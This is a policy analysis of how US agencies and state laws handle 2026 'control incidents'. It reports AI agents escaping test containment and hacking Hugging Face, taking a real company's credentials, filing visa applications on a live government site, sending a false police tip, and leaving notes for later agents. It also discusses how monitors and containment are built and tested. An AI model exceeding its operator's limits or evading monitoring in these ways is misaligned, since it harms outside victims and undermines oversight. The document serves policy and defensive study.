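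By July 23, the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026) in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. The FBI declined to comment the same day, Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. It is unclear which agency led the response.

The FBI usually investigates the attacker while CISA helps the victim. This split made sense while the intruder was unknown. Once OpenAI came forward, the main questions were why the agents had behaved as they did and whether other developers had the same problem. CAISI had the most relevant expertise in the government, but incident response was not one of its tasks.

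In an August 7 letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) warned that a more capable model could compromise critical infrastructure or the financial system if such gaps remained.

On October 16, twelve weeks after OpenAI's announcement, CISA, the NSA and CAISI issued voluntary guidance to AI developers, which was the agencies' main public response. Johnson describes it as the government's most detailed advice on securing the environments where companies test AI models.

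METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is handling much of the outside investigation. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, and Anthropic and AISI also planned reviews by METR. Critics told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic relied too heavily on small organizations like these and should use established incident response firms. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a large security company. A security firm can trace what the agents did to a network, but explaining why they did it takes people who study models.

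## The October 2026 federal guidance on control incidents

On October 16, 2026, NIST's center, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". It sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that do things nobody told them to do. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that it focuses particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased and had reduced safeguards.

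The White House was setting up its own reporting process at the same time. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The day before the guidance came out, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a way for developers to disclose them. The task force is interested in every kind of incident with advanced models, including hacks and jailbreaks, while the three agencies wrote about the narrower case in which an agent itself crosses a limit.

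### What makes an event a control incident

In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break limits its operator has set. These limits can be policies, technical controls or security measures, but their purpose must be to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight.

The definition has no threshold for "significant". An agent that opens one wrong web page during a test has probably not caused an incident, and an agent that steals a company's credentials has, but many events will fall in between. The agencies advise each organization to write its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company may record an event as an incident while another would ignore it.

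An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it, regardless of why the agent did so. Reward hacking would count, and so would a mistake about whether a target was real.

The limits can be "explicit or implicit", which matters because no operator can write down everything an agent must not do. The benefits office might tell its agent which files to open but not think to forbid emailing a claimant's employer. The office could still reasonably say that the job implied this limit. But people will notice many implicit limits only after an agent has crossed them, and a company that wants a clean record could deny that a limit existed.

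An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the operator's organization. By this definition, OpenAI probably had at least two control incidents before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet without permission in late May and had taken over an internal service by July 5.

An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how the definition applies in practice. According to Hoefer, the company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Nobody had told it to use the real website, so its actions were uninstructed, and the instruction to use a practice copy was an explicit limit. The actions were less clearly significant, because the department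 processed none of the applications, but the model had repeatedly moved from a test into a working government service. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident, which seems right.

The agencies also define a control near-miss, an event that stops short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a network filter had blocked the visa applications, the episode would have been a near-miss. Hoefer argues that near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. However, there may be too many near-misses to examine. If only 1% of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed had contained one, its staff would have had about 1,400 to examine.

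### When an attacker is behind the agent's actions

The agencies explain in a footnote that an action counts as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately put in the model. The pay slip with white text therefore did not cause a control incident, even though the benefits office never wanted its assistant to send out strangers' files. "Instructed" is an odd word for following a criminal's instruction, but it separates attacks from cases in which an agent crosses a limit by itself.

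Some events will involve both. Suppose the text in the pay slip asks for ten files. The assistant finds that it lacks permission to open them, so it breaks into an administrator's account. The attacker asked for the files but not for a break-in. According to the footnote, the agencies would not treat the attacker's instructions as the "primary cause" of a control incident. But the office could argue that the break-in went beyond those instructions and was a control incident in its own right, and the definition does not settle whether it was.

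### The AI system as source or target

The agencies compare their definition of a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, with the older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or information is the target.

NIST had been working toward this distinction since at least May. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides by a co-author of NIST's general incident response guideline, separated incidents in which AI is the victim or target from those in which it has another role, such as when an attacker uses it to write more convincing phishing emails or a defender uses it as a decoy. In both examples someone is using the AI system for a purpose, whereas the October definition covers agents whose actions nobody asked for.

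One event can belong to both categories. When Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company's credentials during a test and reached the company's production data, the company had a cybersecurity incident. Under the older definition, it was unclear whether Anthropic had one too, since its own systems were unharmed. The new definition resolves this because it is based on what the agent did and whether its operator had ruled that out.

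Stealing credentials is surely significant, and nobody had told the model to attack a real company. Anthropic had not explicitly limited where the model could look, but it had described the exercise as a simulation, which implied that real companies were off limits.

The dispute over whether the faulty test setup was to blame matters less here, because the definition depends on the limits the operator set, regardless of what the agent believes about its surroundings. So even the models that stopped when they recognized a real target would have caused control incidents, though probably less severe ones.

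The two categories overlap only in part. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside computing include agents that operate physical equipment, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions without authorization. At the water utility, an agent that is only supposed to recommend a chlorine dose might open the valve itself, and the utility's data could still remain accurate and confidential. Another listed example, an agent that exploits a weakness left by human error, fits less well because many ordinary hacks begin that way.

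| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident under federal law? |
|---|---|---|
| White text in a pay slip makes the assistant leak files | No, an attacker directed it | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 takes a real company's credentials during a test | Yes, for Anthropic | Yes, for the company |
| A model files practice visa applications on the real website | Probably | Doubtful, since the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems |
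| An agent that may only recommend a chlorine dose opens the valve | Yes | Possibly, if it broke a security rule |
| A fraud-detection model wrongly reports that most claims are forgeries | No, it broke no limit | Uncertain |

### Preparing for an incident

The agencies arrange the practices in five stages and link them to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and general incident response guideline, so a security team can add the practices to procedures it already uses. This fits the White House's request to make AI part of existing doctrine.

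| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organization and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties; 9. Notice to the government; 10. Public disclosure |

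The technical controls limit each agent to the access and connections its task requires, on the assumption that the agent will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

The second practice begins with the criteria and severity scores mentioned above, which are mainly useful for deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of event. A developer might let the testing team deal with an agent that reads a forbidden file, wake an executive if an agent reaches the internet, and call the government if one enters another organization's systems. With a written scale, OpenAI's on-call staff might have advised stopping the test in June, but only if whoever wrote the scale had thought of agents cooperating to cheat.

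The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. The plan had included no such drills. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted exercises for agent malfunctions, according to 商傳媒's *NIST揭AI資安應變缺口 監控與鑑識面臨挑戰* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary of NIST's report on the event.

Developers should also create a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. This would help a victim who knows whose agent is responsible, though Hugging Face did not know this in its own case.

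Finally, the agencies encourage developers to work with independent auditors. According to Johnson of CyberScoop, the auditors would assess the controls on agents and the monitoring of tests.

### Noticing and stopping an agent

The agencies caution developers against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their agents. Johnson reports that the leading developers now do nearly that. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that the companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because the tests produce so much data.

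The companies have a point, since one person spending five minutes on each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review would need nearly six years of full-time work. A developer could instead let software pick out suspicious runs for people to check, and have them also check a random sample of the rest to see what the software missed.

The fourth practice is to test the monitors and protect them from interference. Developers could have an agent deliberately break a rule in a harmless way and see whether anyone receives an alert. They should also look for places where agents could leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's agents had done.

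After an incident, the developer should preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did. Hoefer reports that the agencies want tamper-resistant logs, which matters because an agent that gains control of a computer may be able to alter the records stored on it. The agencies also want developers to find the root cause and write an after-action report.

The agencies also recommend that developers use each test computer only once where possible, so that an agent cannot leave anything behind for the next agent. Wiping the computer would also destroy any evidence in its logs, so developers have to copy the logs somewhere else first.

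The agencies recommend a shutdown policy that sets out the response to particular scenarios, with software that enforces it automatically. The policy has to cover the agent's tools and online services as well as the computer it runs on.

The agencies also want executives to be briefed on the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Reaching an executive at night could take an hour, during which an agent could do a lot of damage. The advice makes most sense if software or junior staff are allowed to stop a test at any time, and only an executive can restart it.

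### Conditions for starting again

Before agents resume their work, the developer should verify that its containment is sound and strengthen it. This is the practice OpenAI needed most in early July. Fixing the problems it knew about was not enough, because the agents could look for others.

To verify containment, the agencies recommend that both people and AI systems try to break through the controls before anyone relies on them. They add that developers should use AI for this only where an agent that exceeded its task could not harm critical systems. Otherwise, the test could itself become a control incident. The agencies leave for future work how to use AI to attack the controls around critical systems.

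### Telling victims, the government and the public

Another of Anthropic's October disclosures shows how prompt notice depends on monitoring. Hoefer reports that in July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have helped the police more than a stricter duty to notify them.

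*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has some merit, because the agencies wrote the practices for the organizations whose agents cause the damage. Victims may get earlier notice and someone to call, but they have to repair their own systems using ordinary procedures. The developer also holds most of the evidence about what the agent did and why.

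The agencies have created channels for developers to tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about both incidents and near-misses. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, explains why incidents and near-misses might need different treatment. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. If an agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems, the news should reach an official who can act on it that night, whereas a collection of near-misses is more useful to an analyst with time to look for patterns.

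It is also unclear how these channels relate to the process Michael is designing for the White House task force. A developer might have to report the same event several times, in different formats, while still trying to contain it. Participants in the May workshop asked for common report formats, which would be more useful if the task force adopted them too.

The tenth practice, sharing information with the public, has already helped one company discover incidents. Anthropic found its three only because OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to search its records. But candid reports carry the legal risk that McGregor described, and Hoefer adds that prosecutors, as well as plaintiffs, could use them. A company's lawyers would worry most about the root-cause analyses and after-action reports that the agencies recommend. Companies may therefore tell the government more than they tell the public,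 which would leave smaller developers with less to learn from.

### Errors that break no limit

An AI system can do serious harm without exceeding its task. Suppose employers adopt a new pay slip format, and the benefits office's assistant misreads the slips and rejects thousands of valid claims. Families lose money they are owed, but this is not a control incident because the assistant only did its assigned job badly. The error would count as a malfunction in the categories that NIST staff proposed in May.

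The definition counts only limits on the task's scope and limits meant to ensure human oversight. Otherwise, someone could argue that every error is a control incident, since every operator implicitly forbids mistakes.

Even so, doing a task badly can be hard to distinguish from breaking a limit. The agent that deleted genuine records may have compared them and misjudged them, which would be an error within its task, or it may have deleted them because an empty queue would look like success, which would mean it had abandoned the task. The damage is the same in both cases, and the office may be unable to tell which happened without a record of the agent's reasoning.

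### Unclear instructions and unknown attackers

The agencies advise operators to give agents instructions that clearly identify the task and its limits, rather than vague tasks such as "clean up the database". Their definition depends less on written rules than the older federal one does. It counts implicit limits, so an incident can meet the definition even if the operator wrote no limits down.

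The agencies have described control incidents in two ways. In a press release on October 20, the NSA (2026) called them significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". The guidance does not require an effect on the outside world, and it refers to the operator, who may not be the user. If a clerk asks the agent to pay a friend's claim against the office's rules, the user intended the payment but the operator had forbidden it. Whether this is a control incident under the guidance would depend on whether the clerk counts as the operator, an attacker or neither. The NSA's description is easier to understand, but an organization deciding what to report should use the definition in the guidance.

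Both versions are hard to apply when nobody knows whether an attacker was involved. Hugging Face's responders assumed they were dealing with an attacker, and only OpenAI could correct them. Even the operator may be wrong. An office might treat an event as a control incident for weeks before learning that someone had planted a backdoor in the model.

Agents can also influence each other. In the British tests, one agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Those instructions came from neither the operator nor an attacker in the usual sense. The definition refers to "one or more" agents, so the simplest solution is to treat the episode as one control incident. That would be harder if the agents belonged to different companies, since each could blame the other's agent.

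### Systems already in use

The definition covers incidents during development, testing and use. But the agencies wrote the practices primarily for organizations that train or test agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to organizations that deploy agents. The NSA went further in its press release, strongly encouraging every organization that uses AI to adopt the practices and calling them particularly crucial for people who defend national security systems.

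The benefits office could follow the advice to restrict the agent's access, rehearse a shutdown and decide which events are serious enough to report without much trouble. But it would need the developer's help to find out why an agent had crossed a limit, and NIST has yet to clarify how the two should divide responsibilities. NIST also plans a working group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, according to 商傳媒.

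All ten practices are voluntary for both developers and deployers. The White House task force said that developers "must" disclose incidents, but its announcement does not by itself create a legal duty. A separate rule that would make some cyber incident reports mandatory was still awaiting White House review on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, so some developers will report incidents without a rule, but the government has no reliable way to know how many incidents other developers have not reported.

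## Staff, money and legal authority

Most of the AI incident work the White House wanted involves CISA. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts. Revising the playbooks and handling reports of control incidents would add to the remaining staff's work.

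### CISA after the cuts

CISA had about 3,400 employees when Trump returned to office, so losing a third meant losing more than 1,100 people. In its budget for the following year, the administration proposed cutting up to another $707 million and 766 jobs. At about the same time, the acting director, Nick Andersen, told employees that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. Those hires would replace only about a quarter of the people who had left.

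The losses directly affected AI work. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and by May 2026 the agency had not replaced her, even though its playbooks were to require others to consult their own chief AI officers. CISA also missed the first round of access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, although other agencies got it. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to share threat information with.

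When CISA's own passwords leaked in May 2026, the agency had to write its playbook during the incident, as it admitted in a review published in July. Constantin reports that a journalist had alerted CISA to the leak. The staff cuts may not explain the lack of a playbook, because CISA could have written one years earlier, when it had more people. Some experts also doubted that CISA was effective before the cuts, so it is hard to say how much the cuts have weakened it.

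Demand for CISA's help rose sharply in the autumn. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that the FBI, ODNI and the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture disclosed breaches within a few weeks. CISA would not say how many agencies had suffered AI-assisted attacks, and some of the disclosed breaches may not have involved AI.

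Incident response firms said they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, so an agency that CISA could not help might also struggle to hire a private firm.

Canadian officials described attacks in which hackers went from choosing a target to controlling privileged cloud accounts in under three hours. A federal agency has an hour to report an incident to CISA, and CISA has an hour to reply. If both took the full hour, they would use up most of the time such an attack takes, even if the agency noticed it immediately.

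People directed these attacks, but the same responders would have to deal with a federal AI agent that broke into a contractor's network on its own. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November CISA gave its staff guidance on major risks and the agency's ability to respond to them. Such planning can help a short-staffed agency set priorities, but it doesn't add responders.

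### The case that AI can make up the difference

The administration argues that AI tools can do much of the defensive work and that the rest of the government can help. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), released in late November, describes a coordinated effort to modernize federal systems.

Much of that effort rests on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main instructions were:

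- CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems, expand services that use AI for defense, and help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.
- The Treasury had 30 days to form the voluntary clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, after consulting CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director.
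- The government's personnel office had 60 days to expand a program for hiring cybersecurity specialists.
- The NSA was to decide which AI models have such advanced hacking abilities that they count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

A good argument for this approach is that a rural hospital with one computer technician will never have a team of security researchers, but an AI tool could check its systems every night. Attackers already use AI to work faster, and CISA could not match them by hiring alone. The agency also moved quickly. IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that, about a week after the order, Andersen promised federal agencies access to an AI platform within days. Officials also considered having CISA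 use Mythos to scan agencies' networks, according to Kelley's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

Specialists at IANS, a security advisory firm, doubted that CISA had the staff to make this work. Lisa Perdelwitz worried that its programs would be "administratively complete" without being effective. Aaron Turner expected the remaining staff to use AI tools to evaluate AI models because they would have no time to do it themselves. IANS stands to gain from these doubts, since it sells advice to companies that want to rely less on the government, but they are plausible.

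Staff also have to fix the flaws that a scan finds. If a scan of the benefits office's network turns up 500 flaws and its staff can fix 20 a week, clearing the list will take almost six months. In an incident such as the pay slip leak, people with authority still have to make the decisions, even if AI helps with the work. A scanning agent with access to every federal network would also need strict limits, since it could do enormous damage if it strayed from its task.

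The order has two further weaknesses. It adds no money, since agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it deals almost entirely with attackers. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, but the order does not cover agents that break in without instructions. He signed it less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

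### The missing information-sharing center

The AI-ISAC, a planned center for companies and agencies to exchange warnings about AI security threats, does not appear to have opened as of early December 2026. The last clear account of its progress is from February, when Andersen, then the CISA official in charge of cybersecurity, said it was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

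Officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and how to avoid duplicating what companies had already built. Andersen told an industry audience he wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they had to form "a separate, parallel group," Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Some in the industry doubted that a new center was necessary. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own center, welcomed the attention to sharing but wanted to use the existing centers. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this, but its position is reasonable, because a hospital that already gets warnings from the health sector's center may not have anyone to read a second set. The best argument for a new center is that different sectors use the same AI models, but the existing centers could handle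 that if they agreed to pass AI warnings to one another, which would also be quicker to arrange.

The delay has left some of the work to others. Axios described the plan for the Treasury's clearinghouse as a shift away from CISA's central role in warning about flaws. But the clearinghouse concerns weaknesses in software, so it is not an obvious place to report that an agent has started leaving messages for other agents, or that a testing company has connected agents to the internet by mistake. Irregular's faulty setup contributed to break-ins by three developers' models, so an early warning from one developer could have helped the other two. The White House wanted the AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information", and the AI-ISAC's founders would have to decide whether that includes such warnings.

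Any such center also depends on companies being willing to share information about threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them legal protection when they do this and when they monitor their systems, but it is due to expire in December 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that trade associations for infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew the act for ten years. If the act lapses, companies can still share information, but their lawyers will have more reasons to object.

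### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio at about the same time, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official designing the disclosure process for AI developers, is the task force's vice chair.

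Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to do its work. It asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study the risks of AI in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". In the 2025 plan, the White House had treated control mainly as a subject for research. The task force listed it alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity, which suggests that the summer's events had changed the administration's priorities.

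CISA was missing from the announcement, as Geller (2026) noted the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, and the agency still had no visible role a month later. Experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency has worked with utilities and hospitals for years, while an intelligence director and a Pentagon official would have to build many of those relationships from scratch.

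CISA's absence may matter less than it seems. It was one of the three agencies that published the guidance on control incidents on October 16, so the administration had not excluded it from the subject. Senior officials close to the president may also have more influence over AI companies than an agency without a permanent director. But on November 12 the task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). CISA already receives such reports and has spent years writing a rule about them, so it would be odd to design a second system without its help.

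In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that the government name AI as the 17th critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal with Terrence Kelly, argued that CISA was the natural choice because it already managed eight sectors and worked across all of them. AI companies would get incident response help and threat intelligence from the government, often for free.

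In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, said he expected at least the most advanced models to be protected as critical infrastructure one day, but that any attempt to name a lead agency would start a turf war. The Commerce and Treasury departments had already taken more prominent roles. A new sector would also give CISA more companies to help but no additional staff.

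### What CNAS proposed

In the November 2025 CNAS report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers described the plan as an ambitious foundation that still lacked authorities, detailed rules and money. They counted malfunctions and loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI, so their incident response proposals covered more than attacks.

The table lists the proposals closest to incident response.

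| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly | Not adopted; the White House task force took over the coordination |
| Create a group on AI and national security, led by OSTP and the National Security Council | Partly adopted; the task force does similar work under other officials |
| Prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing, in case voluntary sharing fails | In discussion; the task force is working on reporting standards |
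| Involve AI companies in revising CISA's response playbooks | No revised playbooks |
| Include the AI industry in the AI-ISAC | No center yet, though officials wanted industry to help lead it |
| Hold regular exercises with companies and nonprofits | No public sign of a regular series |
| Review incidents afterward and share the lessons | Proposed in a bill |
| Discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries | No public sign of it |

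The administration acted mainly on the proposals for coordination at the top of government. It has made less progress on the practical ones, such as exercises and playbooks, although these would cost little compared with the damage from a serious incident. The task force came after OpenAI's disclosure and may have been a response to that more than to CNAS's advice, so the overlap doesn't prove that officials were following CNAS. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), published six days after the disclosure, called the break-in a shift "from theory to reality".

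The proposal for reviews would fill a gap that the Trump administration widened in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board, which the Biden administration created in 2022, was a panel of officials and outside experts that studied major cyberattacks and published its findings. A bill in Congress would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks.

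OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI chose their own outside reviewers, and each reviewer sees mainly what its host shows it. A new federal body with the power to demand records could compare the incidents at all the developers and at Irregular, which these reviewers cannot do. The body's value would depend on whether it had that power, which the old board lacked, and on its scope. If it investigated only hacks, it would not cover an agent that deleted a benefits office's records using permissions it already had.

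### Who has to report what

No federal law clearly requires an AI developer to report that its agent has escaped from a test. Existing rules cover other organizations or other events.

| Who reports | What | To whom, and how quickly | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal agencies | Every cybersecurity incident | CISA, within an hour | In force |
| Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA, within 72 hours for incidents and 24 hours for payments | Waiting for a final rule |
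| Developers of the most advanced AI models, under California law | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| Large developers of such models, under New York law | Critical safety incidents | The state, within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| AI developers, under the October federal guidance | Control incidents and near-misses | NIST, the NSA and CISA, with no fixed deadline | Voluntary |

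The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 requires critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents, but they need not comply until CISA finishes a rule that says who must report what. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 but missed the law's October 2025 deadline for finishing it. In February 2026, Andersen told Cybersecurity Dive that he hoped for an announcement within weeks. The rule was still pending in November, awaiting White House review.

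Even a finished rule would help only a little with control incidents, because organizations would report only incidents that happen to their own systems. If the rule had applied to both companies in July, Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in, and OpenAI might have had to report that its agents read secrets on its own network. OpenAI would probably not have had to report what its agents did to Hugging Face, although it was the only company that could explain it.

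### How the two states treat loss of control

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put the duty on the company that made the model. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
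- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophe here means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

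The third item uses the words "loss of control", but the fourth may be more useful because it does not require anyone to get hurt. Suppose an agent that is only supposed to recommend chlorine doses at the water utility opens the valve itself and makes 20 people ill. The developer would probably have to report a loss of control. If a worker closed the valve before anyone got ill, the developer would have to report the event only if the agent had also deceived the developer and the deception pointed to a much greater danger. Both cases would be control incidents under the federal definition.

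The summer's break-ins injured nobody, so they do not count as loss of control under California's law. OpenAI's case might fit the fourth item, because its agents got around its controls and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But a lawyer could argue that the agents bypassed OpenAI's defenses without deceiving it, or that the break-in did not show a materially higher risk of a disaster on that scale.

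New York's legislature originally chose a wider definition. The bill it passed in June 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That would have fit the summer's incidents much better, though developers could still have disputed the evidence of risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the final law largely follows California's definition. The two laws now differ mainly in their deadlines and in who enforces them. From January, a company that has to report an incident in both states will have 72 hours to tell New York and, unless lives are at risk, 15 days to tell California.

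The voluntary federal guidance has the widest definition of loss of control, while the binding state laws cover only a small share of such events. State legislators had reason to write narrower rules, because a legal duty with penalties needs a clearer boundary than advice does. "Death or injury" is easy to recognize, whereas companies could argue for months about whether an agent's actions were "significant". But injury is a poor test of how much people can learn from an incident, because a break-in that hurts nobody may have the same cause as one that shuts down a hospital.

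### Should reporting be mandatory?

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing for AI. In their letter, they also called for stricter tests of whether models can escape from the environments that contain them (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June, however, stated that its section on advanced models did not authorize any compulsory licensing or approval. Requiring companies to report incidents is much less restrictive than requiring licenses, because a company can release its model first and report only if something goes wrong.

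Supporters of mandatory reporting can point to the summer of 2026. If OpenAI had been required to report the agents its staff saw reaching the internet in May, officials would have had about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face to ask questions and warn other developers. If Google learned of its incidents from Irregular in late July, a 72-hour rule would have required it to tell the government by early August. Constantin notes that some companies disclosed incidents only after independent researchers had found them.

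Voluntary reporting has worked in some cases. Anthropic found its three incidents and published them within a week, though no federal rule required it to. But a rule is meant for companies that are unwilling to do this. Egan and colleagues expected voluntary sharing to weaken as companies had more to lose from openness, so they wanted the government to have a plan for mandatory reporting ready. Their position is a reasonable compromise, although officials would have to decide in advance how little reporting would show that the voluntary approach had failed. Otherwise, officials could keep waiting for better evidence while companies withheld it.

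Opponents object first to the cost. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations and cost industry and government $2.6 billion over 11 years. The objection is serious for a small water utility, whose only technician would have to fill in forms while trying to restore the pumps. It is much weaker for the few AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

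Legal exposure is a stronger objection, since both prosecutors and victims could use a developer's report against the developer. The Justice Department formed an AI task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases, and the task force is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). A company's lawyers may hesitate to send a frank account of its mistakes to a body with such close ties to prosecutors.

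This fear could make mandatory reports less useful than voluntary ones. A company that has 72 hours to report and could be fined may send a few careful sentences that explain nothing. It may also search less thoroughly for incidents, because the duty to report usually begins when the company discovers one. Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing its records. Under a badly designed rule, a company that never searched would not have to report anything.

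Congress dealt with part of this problem in CIRCIA. Once the reporting duty applies, nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report, courts cannot admit the report as evidence, and regulators cannot punish the company using information obtained only from the report. Victims can still sue using evidence from elsewhere. Congress could give AI developers the same protection and also require them to monitor their agents, so that they could not use ignorance as an excuse.

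Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents to federal investigators. Pilots can report near-misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and those who do usually avoid penalties for unintentional violations. A similar system for AI could require developers to report the most serious control incidents and encourage them to share the rest. NASA employs experienced pilots and controllers to read the reports, and an AI reporting system would need readers who understand how models behave. Most of those people now work for the companies that would be sending the reports.
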